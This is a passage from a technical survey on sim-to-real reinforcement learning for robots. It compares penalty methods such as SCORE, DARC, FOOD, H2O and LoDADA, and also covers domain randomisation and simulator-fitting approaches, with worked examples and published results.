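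A flow policy has a similar problem, because its noise usually comes from a normal distribution, which is unbounded. A steering policy can choose a $z$ so extreme that it almost never appeared in training, and nothing guarantees that the resulting action resembles a demonstration. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, however, say that a standard diffusion policy, a close relative of a flow policy, maps any noise vector to an action like those in its training data.

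Zhang and colleagues found otherwise when learning policies from fixed recordings. With unbounded normal noise, their policy took actions far outside the data and learned nothing. Limiting the noise to a central region helped, but the result depended heavily on the region's size, which then has to be tuned much like a penalty weight. Their own method draws the noise from a ball of fixed radius and keeps the chosen noise inside it. Using the same settings on 40 simulated tasks, it did better overall than competitors with hand-tuned settings.

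Even then, the guarantee only limits the improved policy to actions the base network can generate. If the base network generates an action that no person demonstrated, the improved policy can use it too.

### Supported actions and impossible trajectories

A limit on actions does not directly limit the states they lead to. Suppose the building's recordings include ten attempts at the shortcut, all of which ended at the barrier. The shortcut is then a supported action, but in the simulator it still leads to the goal and earns 10, so steering learns to take it every time. A penalty on transitions would discourage this, because no recording shows the robot taking the shortcut and reaching the goal.

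Discarding failed runs would remove the shortcut, but it could also remove useful behaviour. Yu and colleagues deliberately recorded misses and drops followed by new attempts, because these taught the robot to recover.

A sequence of supported actions can still be one the real system would never produce. Suppose a person carrying a cup speeds up their arm in one step out of ten. Speeding up is then a supported action, so a steering policy may choose it ten times in a row, which the base policy would do about once in ten billion attempts. If the simulated fingers grip too well, the cup stays in the hand in simulation when it would slip out in reality. After a few such steps, the arm is also moving faster than in any recording. The base policy still produces actions at that speed, but there are no demonstrations to show whether they are sensible.

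SCORE's results suggest that drifting into unfamiliar states through a series of supported actions was not a serious problem on these tasks. The soft version failed in 11 of 121 real trials, and Yu and colleagues attribute its failures mainly to the precision that contact requires. The policy also chooses a new action from fresh observations ten times a second, which gives it a chance to correct small deviations before they grow. Longer tasks would give more opportunity for this drift.

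### Limiting where a policy goes

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares limits on actions with limits on visitation in a related problem, where the dynamics are right but the reward is wrong. The proxy reward tracks the true reward in the situations a trusted base policy encounters, but training may push the policy being trained into situations where the proxy does not track it.

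Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward over the base policy. One of their proofs uses a case like the following, in which a policy almost always starts in a good room and can leave through a one-way door. The base policy takes the door with probability 1% at each step, and another policy takes it with probability 2%. Both have the same support, and the KL divergence between their actions at each step is only 0.004. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the share of discounted time spent in the good room falls from a half to a third. A support constraint would also permit a policy that takes the door immediately, which would reduce the share to about 1%.

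They can give a guarantee by comparing state-action visitation. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence, written $\chi^2$, which is the average under the new policy of $\mu^{\pi}/\mu^{\text{base}} - 1$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the pairs that the base policy visits. If the new policy visits no pair that the base policy never visits, then

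$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu^{\pi} \,\|\, \mu^{\text{base}})}\right).$$

Each gain is the change in average reward from the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

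This guarantee requires a support constraint on visitation and includes a penalty for differences in frequency. The penalty can be large when the best behaviour is rare. For example, if the fast pick-up makes up 10% of the recordings, a policy that always chooses it has a chi-squared divergence of 9 from them.

The difference between the two limits was largest in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, so every dose looked normal while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true return, in thousands, at the best penalty weight tried.

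| Training | True return |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on state-action visitation | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on state-action visitation | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The penalties on actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. The penalties on visitation achieved most of the possible improvement. They also did better than the action penalties in a small gridworld and in simulations of a pandemic and traffic, though only slightly in traffic. A support constraint on actions would be no safer here, because it permits every policy whose actions have a finite KL divergence from the base policy's.

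The choice between limiting a policy's actions and limiting its visitation makes no difference if the policy acts only once, as when a chatbot's whole reply counts as one action. It can matter for a robot hand, which acts many times and can reach the same state through different sequences of actions.

If a visitation limit were applied to SCORE, the source of the comparison data would matter. Running the base policy in the simulator is easy, but if that policy sometimes takes the shortcut, its simulated runs will reach the goal too. The barrier shows up only in real runs, and Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm collects new runs of the base policy in every round of training, so each round would require more real runs.

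### Behaviour that the demonstrations lack

If no recording shows the robot taking the side corridor, hard steering cannot select that route. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues similarly found that steering worked with base policies of varying quality as long as they showed some behaviour that solved the task.

Yu and colleagues tested this limit by having the robot try to pick up a carrot. A SCORE policy trained to grasp a bottle picked it up 22% of the time. They then put a carrot in the simulator and steered the bottle-grasping base policy again, which raised real success to 67%. That base policy occasionally pinched the bottle by its neck, and steering made the pinch more frequent. Steering a base policy trained on cups failed because its demonstrations contained no pinch to select.

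The original policies also failed when the researchers placed extra cubes around the bottle, which made the observations unfamiliar. Training the steering policy with the cubes present in simulation raised success to 56%, but only on one side of the workspace. The researchers suspect that the base policy could not distinguish the bottle from the cubes. The demonstrations included suitable grasps, but the base policy may not have generated them in a scene that looked so different.

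## How much real-system data the penalty needs, and from where

Every method described so far depends on what its real recordings contain. SCORE, for example, could not pick up the carrot when it steered a policy whose demonstrations contained no pinch. A better formula cannot remove this dependence. Suppose two buildings have the same simulator, but only one has a barrier across the shortcut. A penalty calculated from the simulator alone is the same for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. An engineer could write a penalty for the barrier by hand, but only after someone had learned about it from the real building.

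A few runs can miss much of what the real system does. If a real robot slips in one run out of five, there is a 33% chance that five runs include no slip. If it slips in one run out of a hundred, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a slip.

### What a real transition costs

Robot time is the easiest part of data collection to measure. A robot that chooses ten actions a second, like the arm in SCORE's tests, produces 1,000 transitions in 100 seconds and 100,000 in under three hours, not counting the time people spend between runs. Yu and colleagues put the objects back by hand after every trial, which limited how widely they could vary the starting positions. Running a robot also wears its motors, and a fall can break the robot or hurt someone.

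Daoudi and colleagues warn that collecting data may be risky even after experts have checked the policy. A method that collects data once needs one such check, but DARC collects data throughout training, so it needs either many checks or a safeguard that works for every policy it might produce.

Some methods also need to measure reward in the real system, which isn't always possible. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *DARA*, recorded a real four-legged robot that could not measure its own position, so the recordings contained no rewards. They could still use the recordings to train domain classifiers, which only compare transitions, but not to continue training the policy.

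These costs depend little on how informative the data are, so a thousand transitions from one corridor can cost as much as a thousand spread across the whole building.

### The amounts in common units

The table converts the amounts to transitions and to robot time at ten actions a second. The SCORE figures assume ten-second demonstrations.

| Method | Real data | Transitions | Robot time | Who or what acted |
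|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOOD | 5 trajectories | 500 to 1,000 | 50 to 100 seconds | Policy trained in the simulator |
| SCORE, one task | 90 to 170 demonstrations | 9,000 to 17,000 | 15 to 28 minutes | A person |
| DARAIL | 1 step per 100 simulated | 10,000 per million simulated | 17 minutes | Policies in training |
| DARC | 1 step per 10 simulated | 100,000 per million simulated | 2.8 hours | Policy in training |

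The reported amount of real data used by FOOD may be too low. Daoudi and colleagues say five trajectories contain 500 transitions on the pendulum and 1,000 on the other tasks. But episodes on the altered pendulum last 500 steps, so five complete ones would contain 2,500 transitions, and the published figures may be for a single trajectory. Even at 5,000 transitions, FOOD would use a twentieth of the real data that DARC collects during a million simulated steps. On most tasks, FOOD uses five real trajectories to guide training on about 40,000 simulated ones.

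The rates for DARC and DARAIL are choices that can change with the task. In their frozen-joint tests, Guo and colleagues gave DARC only 20,000 real steps in total. The four kinds of data also contain different information. A demonstration shows a person performing the task, usually successfully, while a transition collected for DARC shows what the current policy does, including its mistakes.

### What more data changes

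Daoudi and colleagues repeated their tests of FOOD and DARC on seven tasks with 5, 10, 25 and 50 trajectories. (They write in their appendix that these came from the source environment, but they almost certainly mean the altered one.) The number of trajectories made little difference to either method on most tasks. They attribute this to the classifiers, which seem to need only a few examples.

On the Ant with a broken leg and the heavier half-cheetah, more trajectories lowered FOOD's return. Daoudi and colleagues had discarded runs in which the robot fell straight away, but they suggest the larger sets still included mediocre runs that misdirected the penalty. They did not test this by removing those runs. The explanation is plausible, because fifty runs of a slow gait give a more accurate picture of that gait than five do, but no example of a faster one.

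On the half-cheetah with more foot friction, DARC overtook FOOD once both had more data. DARC's classifiers can learn from mediocre runs as well as good ones, which may explain why.

Yu and colleagues tested how the number of demonstrations affects SCORE on a cube-pinching task. Adding demonstrations barely improved the base policy but greatly improved the steered policy, which reached 100% success with 100 demonstrations.

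They then compared two sets of 110 demonstrations that shared the same 70 clean grasps. One set added 40 more clean grasps, and the other added 40 in which the person deliberately missed, dropped or knocked the cube and then recovered. The retries did not improve the base policy, but with steering, success was 40% for the set of clean grasps and 100% for the set with retries. Because the sets were the same size, the gain came from the retries.

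Even demonstrations that failed improved the results of steering. Yu and colleagues trained one base policy on 40 demonstrations from the right side of the workspace, and another on the same 40 plus 10 from the left in which the arm moved towards the object but never grasped it. The extra ten did not improve the base policy, but they raised success after steering from 30% to 64%. In a third test, they trained one base policy on the recordings for the cube, a bottle and a credit card. Its success on the bottle fell from 90% to 60% because it mixed up the three ways of grasping. Steering raised this to 100%. When they placed the cube anywhere in the wider area used for bottles, the steered policy succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 55% for one based on the cube recordings alone.

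Whether to keep a bad run therefore depends on the method. FOOD's penalty encourages the policy to copy common mistakes, while SCORE can leave out a mistake and keep the recovery that follows it. An engineer recording data for SCORE also can't judge the recordings by the base policy's performance, because in all three tests the data that most helped steering barely improved the base policy or made it worse.

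### Regions that nobody recorded

If all the real data come from a cautious robot that always takes the detour, the recordings contain nothing about the shortcut, which is where the simulator is wrong.

DARC's correction can then fail to detect the exploit. Without any real attempts at the shortcut, both classifiers' odds of "real" are zero and the correction is undefined. Suppose that each classifier avoids this by acting as if it had seen one extra real example of whatever it is judging. If the real robot has tried the shortcut $n$ times and hit the barrier every time, the correction for a simulated success is

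$$\log\frac{1}{N} - \log\frac{n+1}{N} = -\log(n+1),$$

where $N$ is the number of simulated trips along the shortcut. With no real attempts, the correction is zero and the robot takes the shortcut. One collision gives a correction of $-0.69$. The shortcut earns 3 more than the detour in the simulator, so at a penalty weight of 1 it takes 20 collisions before the detour scores higher. A neural network would not count in this way, and it might generalise correctly from barriers elsewhere. But with no real attempts at the shortcut, it has no direct evidence about what happens there.

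FOOD's imitation reward is more cautious in this situation. A large enough penalty weight keeps the robot on the detour, though it also rules out the side corridor, as before. DARC's penalty treats anything missing from the recordings as having no known simulator fault, while FOOD's treats it as unlike the real data. Neither penalty indicates whether the simulator is wrong there.

Someone has to record a robot taking the shortcut, because more recordings of the cautious robot do not help. The recording of ANYmal D's flawless walks had the same gap, since it contained no falls. For a car or a patient, the equivalent of taking the shortcut may be unacceptable. An engineer can make collisions less damaging by padding the barrier or driving slowly, but the data then come from padded barriers and slow approaches.

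Running the exploiting policy on the real system is an efficient way to find its exploit, because the policy goes straight to it. This is a reason to collect data repeatedly, as DARC does. Once the penalty rules out the shortcut, the policy may learn to exploit another fault, such as a lift that works in the simulator but is out of service in the real building. Data from the first policy contain nothing about the lift. If there are several such faults, each may need its own round of real runs, and in each round the robot attempts something that fails.

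### Learning in the simulator how to explore

A simulator can also help decide which real data to collect. Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that exploring usually demands less precision than completing a task. The simulator may need accurate friction to train a policy that pushes an object to an exact spot, but not one that touches the object in enough different ways to reveal how it slides.

The proof that direct transfer can need exponentially many episodes uses an example like a row of 50 rooms, each with a left and a right door. Going left 49 times leads to the last room, whose exit leads to the best reward in reality but works differently in the simulator. The simulator's best policy always goes right. If the robot explores by choosing doors at random, it reaches the last room about once in $2^{49}$ runs. But the simulator is correct about the first 49 rooms, so a policy trained in it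 to reach the last room also gets there in reality on the first attempt.

The general method has four steps:

1. For each time step of the task, train a set of policies in the simulator that together reach as wide a variety of states and actions as possible.
2. Run them in the real system up to that step, then act at random for the rest of the run.
3. Fit a new policy to the real data.
4. Test this policy and the simulator's best policy in the real system, and keep the better one.

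The random actions in the second step are necessary because policies that cover everything the simulator distinguishes can still miss a distinction that exists only in reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the exploratory policies come close enough for a short burst of random actions to cover what they miss.

Their theorem gives a number of real episodes sufficient to learn a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Up to a logarithmic factor, this number is proportional to $d^2H^{16}/\varepsilon^8$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. This is polynomial in $H$, whereas direct transfer with random exploration can require on the order of $2^H$ episodes. However, $H^{16}$ is larger than $2^H$ for tasks of up to about 108 steps. The theorem proves that exponential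 growth is avoidable, but it doesn't show how many episodes a real task would need.

The theorem also requires a very accurate simulator. If $\delta$ is the largest total variation between simulated and real next-state probabilities, the condition is

$$\delta \le \frac{\lambda}{64\,d\,H A^3},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\lambda$, which is at most $1/d$, measures how easily policies can reach the least accessible features in the simulator. Substituting this into the earlier limit of $2H^2\delta$ on the loss from direct transfer gives at most $H/256$ when there are two actions. The simulator's best policy therefore already comes within 0.4% of the largest return that $H$ steps could give. In a task that pays at every step, there is little left to gain. In one that pays only once, at the end, the same amount can be a large share of the reward.

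The experiments are more persuasive because their simulators were much less accurate. In one, a real robot arm had to push a puck to the edge of a table. Policies trained in simulation for this task failed on the real arm, even when training had varied the table's friction. Wagenmaker and colleagues also trained 15 exploratory policies for 20 million simulated steps, rewarding them partly for the task and partly for behaving in ways that a classifier could tell apart. Further training on the real arm succeeded in all six runs that used data from the exploratory policies, and in none that used data from the transferred task policy.

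The results were similar with simulators in place of the real system. In one task, an arm with chopsticks had to touch a hanging ball and earned reward only on contact. The transferred policy never touched the ball, so it got no reward to learn from, while the exploratory policies touched it occasionally, which was often enough to learn the task. In another task, hammering a nail, direct transfer learned more slowly than using the exploratory policies and had a much lower final success rate.

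These experiments used the real data to train a policy directly, not to estimate a penalty, but the same runs could train a domain classifier. In the building, a varied set of policies would probably include one that tries the shortcut. That policy would hit the barrier, because the method does nothing to make exploration safe. The experiments tested the method with a puck on a table, where unsafe exploration does little harm. Exploratory policies trained in simulation may also miss behaviour that is impossible in the simulator, such as going through a door that it models as a wall.

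### Learning from a fixed recording

Often the engineer can't run new policies on the real system and has only a recording from it. Learning from a fixed recording is called offline reinforcement learning, and its results are usually worse when the recording is small. Three methods use simulated data to make up for a small recording.

DARA applies DARC's correction to a fixed set of simulated transitions. It trains the two classifiers on both recordings, corrects the reward of every simulated transition, and then passes both recordings to an ordinary offline algorithm. Liu and colleagues tested it with six such algorithms on two simulated robots, the Hopper and the Walker, using four recordings of varying quality for each robot. Each robot's body mass differed between the two systems. The table gives the average score over all 48 combinations, calculated from the published results. A score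 of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert policy.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All the "real" data | 36.1 |
| A tenth of the "real" data | 14.5 |
| A tenth, plus uncorrected simulated data | 19.9 |
| A tenth, plus simulated data with DARA's correction | 25.0 |

Removing nine tenths of the real data lowered the score by 21.6 points, and the simulated data with the correction recovered about half of that loss. In 23 of the 48 combinations, DARA's score was above or within 10% of the score with all the real data.

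The results behind these averages vary widely. With Conservative Q-Learning on one Walker recording, cutting the real data to a tenth lowered the score from 79.2 to 42.9. Adding uncorrected simulated data raised it to 80.0, and the correction raised it only slightly further, to 81.7. On a Hopper recording that included expert runs, the same algorithm scored 98.7 with all the real data, 59.7 with a tenth, and 53.6 when uncorrected simulated data was added to that tenth. The correction raised the score to 99.7. On another Hopper recording, simulated data reduced the score from 9.6 to 1.4, and the correction brought it back only to 3.7.

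For the real four-legged robot, Liu and colleagues trained policies on simulated data and used the real recordings only for the correction. The correction increased the distance the robot covered on a course with stairs by 22% to 59%.

A second method, Hybrid Offline-and-Online RL (H2O), combines a fixed set of recorded real data with a live simulator (Niu, Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *When to Trust Your Simulator*). The real data train the two classifiers, as in DARC, and also directly train the network that predicts future reward. H2O lowers this network's predictions for simulated states and actions where the simulator and the real system differ greatly. It also gives simulated transitions less weight in the network's training if they are unlikely in the real system.

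In a simplified version of the method, the adjustment amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$\beta\,\frac{\omega - \mu_{\text{real}}}{\mu_{\text{real}} + \mu_{\text{sim}}},$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ are how often the state and action occur in the recording and in the policy's simulated runs, and $\omega$ is their share of the total estimated mismatch. Where real data are plentiful and the mismatch is small, the penalty is negative and becomes a bonus. Where there are no real data, it is $\beta\omega/\mu_{\text{sim}}$. This looks like a safeguard against unrecorded regions, but $\omega$ comes from the same classifiers as DARC's correction. If they see no fault in the shortcut because no real robot has tried it, $\omega$ is close to zero and so is the penalty.

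Niu and colleagues tested H2O on the half-cheetah, with the unaltered version as the "real" system and three altered versions as simulators. On a medium-quality recording, Conservative Q-Learning scored 6,066 using the real data alone. H2O scored between 6,848 and 7,212, so the faulty simulators added 13% to 19%. DARC scored between 5,011 and 6,113. On a recording that also included expert runs, DARC did better than H2O with all three simulators, though only slightly with two of them.

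In a test on a real robot that balances on two wheels, H2O used 100,000 transitions recorded while people controlled the robot. H2O kept the robot standing still, while a policy trained only on those transitions lost control after about 12 seconds. The robot fell almost immediately under DARC's policy and under one trained only in simulation.

H2O seems to need recordings of roughly this size. Daoudi and colleagues tried it on three of their tasks with the same small amount of real data they gave FOOD, and it did poorly. They also note that in the H2O paper's own tests, H2O did no better than learning from real data alone when real data was scarce, and sometimes did worse.

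In 2026, *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* reported better results with 5,000 real transitions and a million simulated ones. Its method, LoDADA, sorts transitions into groups (30 or 50 for most tasks) by the state they lead to, and trains a separate domain classifier for each group. It keeps 90% of the simulated transitions in the groups with the least mismatch and 70% in those with the most. It also keeps the policy close to the actions in the real data.

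Across 32 tasks in which gravity or friction changed by a factor of up to ten, LoDADA's average score was 37.7. The best alternative, which generates extra transitions resembling the real ones, averaged 32.7. An ordinary offline algorithm trained on both recordings without correction averaged 28.0, and DARA averaged 27.7, so DARA's correction gave no benefit overall. LoDADA's advantage was uneven. On the half-cheetah under five times normal gravity, it scored 71.1 and the best alternative scored 40.2. With a tenth of the normal friction, however, LoDADA scored 10.0 and DARA scored 26.4.

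LoDADA's performance stayed fairly stable with at least half of the real data, and fell more clearly with only 10% to 20% of it. With that little data, each group contains between 10 and 33 real transitions on average, which is very few for training a classifier. Performance was also generally worse when the real data came from a weaker policy.

That last finding affects how hard the data is to collect. The 5,000 transitions came from a policy already trained to a medium level in the altered system itself, and that training would normally take far more than 5,000 steps. In practice, an engineer would need an existing controller or a human operator to record data of similar quality.

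### When real data make the simulator unnecessary

Real data reduce the error of an estimate made from them, but they don't reduce the error of an unchanged simulator. (An engineer can also use the data to correct the simulator.) Suppose she wants to know how often a push moves a box to its mark. If the true probability is $p$, an estimate from $n$ real pushes has a typical error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Real data become more accurate than a simulator whose probability is wrong by $b$ once

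$$n > \frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and a simulator that predicts 0.9, two real pushes are enough to do better than the simulator. If the simulator is wrong by 0.05, it takes 100, and if it is wrong by 0.01, it takes 2,500. These counts are for one action in one situation, so a task with 1,000 situations that the robot has to learn separately would need up to 2.5 million pushes to do better than a simulator with an error of 0.01. A small amount of real data can therefore replace a rough simulator of a simple task, but there may never be enough to replace a good simulator of a complicated one.

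The data also have to cover what the best policy does. A million recordings of the detour give a very accurate estimate of the detour but no information about the side corridor. Niu and colleagues' simulators were poor: policies trained only in them earned from less than half to three quarters of what policies trained only on the medium-quality recording earned. Combining the simulators with that recording in H2O still improved the result, probably because the policy could try actions that the recording lacked.

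If the engineer can safely run new policies on the real system, she can compare how much real-system time DARC and direct training need. If DARC needs 100,000 real steps and saves a factor of 5 to 10, as in most of its original tests, direct training needs 500,000 to a million steps, which takes 11 to 25 hours longer at ten actions a second. Running an arm on a laboratory table for those extra hours may be cheaper than building a simulator, but running a vehicle that crashes while it learns won't be.

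Direct training needs even less real-system data when the policy can already produce the right behaviour and only has to do so more often. For example, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues steered a robot this way with about 40 real episodes.

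## Repairing or randomising the simulator instead

A penalty leaves the simulator's mistakes in place and trains the policy to avoid them. An engineer could instead vary the simulator so that the policy can't reliably gain reward from any single mistake, or correct it with real data. She could also train the policy in the real system and use the simulator only to learn more from each real transition.

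### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different masses, friction coefficients or delays. It needs no real data. For example, a simulated robot might save time by skidding round a corner, but only if the floor's friction is between 0.49 and 0.51. With friction fixed at 0.5, the trick works every time. If each training run draws its friction uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7, the trick works in 5% of runs and is no longer worth learning. *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields* (2025) varies the delay on a drone's commands so that the policy can't rely on one fixed delay.

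Action noise disturbs the policy's commands without changing the simulator's physics. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 10, but only if the robot hits a simulated corner within 1 degree of the required angle. If noise with a standard deviation of 5 degrees disturbs the robot's heading, the exploit works about 16% of the time and earns 1.6 on average.

Neither method deals with the missing barrier. The shortcut is open at every friction value and requires no precision. Adding more simulators reduces overfitting to any one of them, but not to a mistake they all share. An engineer can add a barrier to a fraction $q$ of the simulated buildings, but only if she already suspects there might be one. The shortcut then earns $10(1-q)$ on average, so a robot that can't see the barrier in advance does better with the detour once $q$ exceeds 0.3.

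The same limit applies to a robot's joints. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that changing a simulator's parameters is equivalent to adding a torque at each joint, and that the simulator's equations fix the form of this torque. Randomised damping, for example, adds a torque proportional to the joint's speed, so it cannot reproduce the torque that a springy joint exerts even when still.

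Cha and colleagues tested this with a simulated humanoid commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second. When they added springs to its joints, two of the three policies trained with domain randomisation collapsed and the third made no progress, though the three had already averaged only 0.42 metres per second without the springs. Policies trained with random forces injected at the joints, a method related to action noise, walked at 0.72 metres per second without springs and 0.06 with them. Their own method takes the extra torques from a small neural network with new random weights in each episode. These torques depend on the robot's state, as a spring's do, and policies trained with them still walked at 0.36 metres per second with the springs.

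On the real humanoid, all three methods performed about equally well on a laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat, every policy trained with domain randomisation fell, every policy trained with the random networks got across, and those trained with random forces had mixed results. The random networks evidently cover more of the unknown faults in joints and floors, but joint torques can't replace a missing wall.

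*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a similar limit in a 2018 test on a four-legged robot. Randomising the dynamics was not enough, and the policy transferred only after the researchers improved the simulated motors and randomised just what remained uncertain.

Randomisation can also reduce performance. A policy that must work on every floor may learn a slow shuffle even when the real floor would allow long strides. Action noise has had mixed results. Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, found that it worked on a simple pendulum but did not produce policies that transferred well on the Hopper and the half-cheetah, even at the best noise level they tried. In the tests by Daoudi and colleagues, however, it beat FOOD on the heavier half-cheetah.

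### Fitting the simulator to real data

An engineer who has some recorded runs of the real system can use them to correct the simulator's parameters. *DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) combines this with randomisation. It sets the simulator to a recorded state, repeats the recorded actions under many random parameter values, and compares the spread of outcomes with the real outcome. It then adjusts the mean and variance of each parameter to make the real outcomes as likely as possible, and trains a policy on simulators with parameters drawn from the fitted distributions. On a simulated Hopper, two recorded runs were enough to recover the masses of its parts.

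The recordings must involve the parameters in question, but they don't have to show the task. If a joint never moves, the data contain nothing about its damping. If the simulator has errors that the parameters can't express, the method widens the parameter ranges to account for them, unless the engineer allows for some unexplained noise.

*An Real-Sim-Real (RSR) Loop Framework for Generalizable Robotic Policy Transfer* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) refits the simulator after each round of training. In a task where a robot arm had to push a block to a target, the first policy let the gripper slip along the block and missed, while the fourth reached the target. Over those rounds, the KL divergence between simulated and real paths fell from 16.4 to 1.0 along one axis and from 36.3 to 0.8 along the other, though not steadily. Unlike a penalty for leaving the recorded data, the training objective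 also rewards the policy for producing unfamiliar data while the simulator is still inaccurate, because such data are more useful for fitting.

Sometimes the engineer can't change the simulator's parameters at all. Grounded action transformation then alters the actions that go into it. One model, trained on real data, predicts the next real state. A second model, trained on simulated data, works out which action would produce that state in the simulator. Together they replace the policy's action $a$ with

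$$g(s,a) = f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s,\, f_{\text{real}}(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose a command of 10 moves a real cart 80 centimetres, but the simulated cart is lighter and needs a command of only 8 to go that far. When the policy outputs 10, the transformation sends 8 to the simulator, so the simulated cart moves 80 centimetres, as the real one would.

Substituting actions only works if some action in the simulator can produce the real result. If a real door opens but its simulated version is a solid wall, no substitute action will take the robot through. Randomness in the real system is also a problem. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) describes the first model as deterministic, so the model predicts one next state even where the real system could produce several.

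The transformation had helped NAO, a small humanoid, reach its fastest known stable walk at the time, with a policy of only 16 parameters. Karnan and colleagues found that it often failed with neural network policies, which have far more parameters. They traced this to errors in the first model feeding into the second. The transformation noticeably changed the actions even when the simulator and the "real" system were identical. Their version trains a single network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the simulated next state is close to the predicted real one. They tested it with a simulated Hopper with a 27% heavier torso as the "real" system. It matched direct training after three rounds of 50 "real" trajectories each, a total of 150, which is thirty times as many as FOOD uses.

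### Matching joint readings in under five minutes

Fitting a simulator to a legged robot is hard because small differences grow quickly, so two runs with the same commands soon stop matching step by step. Tracking the body's position also usually takes a motion-capture system. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (April 2026), Dao and Fern avoid both problems by ignoring the order of events. They compare the simulator with the robot on how often each joint takes each position and speed, and how often the policy issues each command.

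The comparison uses Wasserstein distance, calculated for each joint separately by sorting the simulated and real readings and averaging the differences between them. If a knee's angles are 10, 20 and 30 degrees in simulation and 12, 22 and 35 in reality, the distance is 3 degrees. This method misses coordination between joints, since two legs that move together can have the same individual readings as two that alternate. Dao and Fern argue that the corrections they consider have little effect on coordination. FOOD also compares distributions from simulated and real runs, but it changes the policy to bring them together, whereas Dao and Fern change the simulator.

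Which correction worked depended on the simulator's flaw. In tests between two simulators, Dao and Fern first changed six friction and inertia values. Fitting those values recovered them closely, and the retrained policy performed about as well as one trained on the true simulator. Correcting the same flaw with neural networks brought no improvement. When they then added a spring to one joint, the fitted values produced policies far worse than the original, while a network that added a correcting torque worked well.

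For the hardware tests, they recorded 64 four-second runs of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. With a real spring tied to one leg, the original policy drifted by about two metres in some tests and could not walk sideways in one direction. After they fitted the correcting torque and retrained the policy, the worst drift was about half a metre, and the robot could walk in that direction.

In a second test, the Go2 walked on its hind legs. When told to walk sideways, it drifted 1.2 metres forward before the simulator repair and 0.2 metres after. A few smaller errors grew, although the measurements were taken by hand and the robot could not stand still.

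The method failed on Digit, a humanoid that fell whenever it tried to walk backwards. The recordings therefore contained no successful backward walking, and the fitted simulator did not reproduce the falls. Digit still fell when running policies retrained in that simulator. Adding the falls to the data did not help, because an unstable robot can fall in many ways. Dao and Fern also warn that the fit could match recorded falls by making the simulated robot fail for an arbitrary reason, which would skew any policy trained there.

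### Training the simulator against an adversary

These methods fit the simulator to data from whichever policy the engineer happened to run. In May 2026, Dann and colleagues proposed choosing the data and the simulator together, as a game between two players. One player looks for the policy whose real return differs most from its simulated return, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference:

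$$\min_{\text{sim}} \; \max_{\pi} \; \left| J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \right|.$$

This can favour a simulator other than the one with the lowest average prediction error. Suppose a recording of the building contains 999 trips along the detour and one collision on the shortcut. Simulator A models the detour perfectly but omits the barrier. Simulator B includes the barrier but wrongly makes 2% of detours fail.

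| Simulator | Average error on the recording | Largest gap in return | Route that training picks | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 10 | Shortcut | 0 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.14 | Detour | 7 |

Fitting average error selects A, and the game selects B.

Finding the worst policy exactly is impractical, so the practical method uses a *critic*, a network that learns to distinguish real next states from simulated ones and estimates the Wasserstein distance between them. The simulator is trained to reduce this distance, while a second policy runs in the real system and earns reward for reaching states and actions where the distance is large. Its transitions become training data for the next round.

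The guarantee limits the gap for every policy at once:

$$\max_{\pi} \left| J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \right| \;\le\; \gamma L \, \max_{\pi} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, W(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $W$ is the distance between the real and simulated next states, and $L$ is the most that future return can change per unit of distance. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 5$ per metre and no policy can accumulate more than 0.2 metres of discounted error, then every policy's simulated and real returns differ by at most 1. The policy that does best in the simulator therefore has a real return within 2 of the best possible. Training needs no penalty to achieve this and rules out no good behaviour in advance.

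Dann and colleagues call this result a duality, but they prove only an upper bound. The policy that accumulates the most error need not be the one with the largest gap in return. In the earlier television example, the error-seeking policy would be drawn to errors in predicting the static, although those errors don't affect the task. Dann and colleagues also prove that the game converges if both players follow suitable learning rules, but neural networks don't guarantee that condition.

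The first large experiment measured prediction error on five simulated systems whose starting data under-represented difficult regions, such as foot contacts and joint limits. The new method reduced the error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On a pendulum, this reduction came with a larger average error. The comparison favoured the new method, because it could sample the difficult regions directly while the rival simulator learned only from the starting data.

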